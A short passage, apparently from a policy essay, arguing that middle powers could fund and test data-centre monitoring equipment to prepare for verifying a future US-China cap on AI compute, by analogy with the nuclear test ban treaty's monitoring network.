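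Middle powers could still prepare for a cap even though they cannot impose one. The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, but its signatories, including the United States and China, have built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. This network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A group of middle powers could similarly pay for devices that monitor data centres and test them in their own, so that inspectors would have working equipment if the United States and China ever agreed to let them in.
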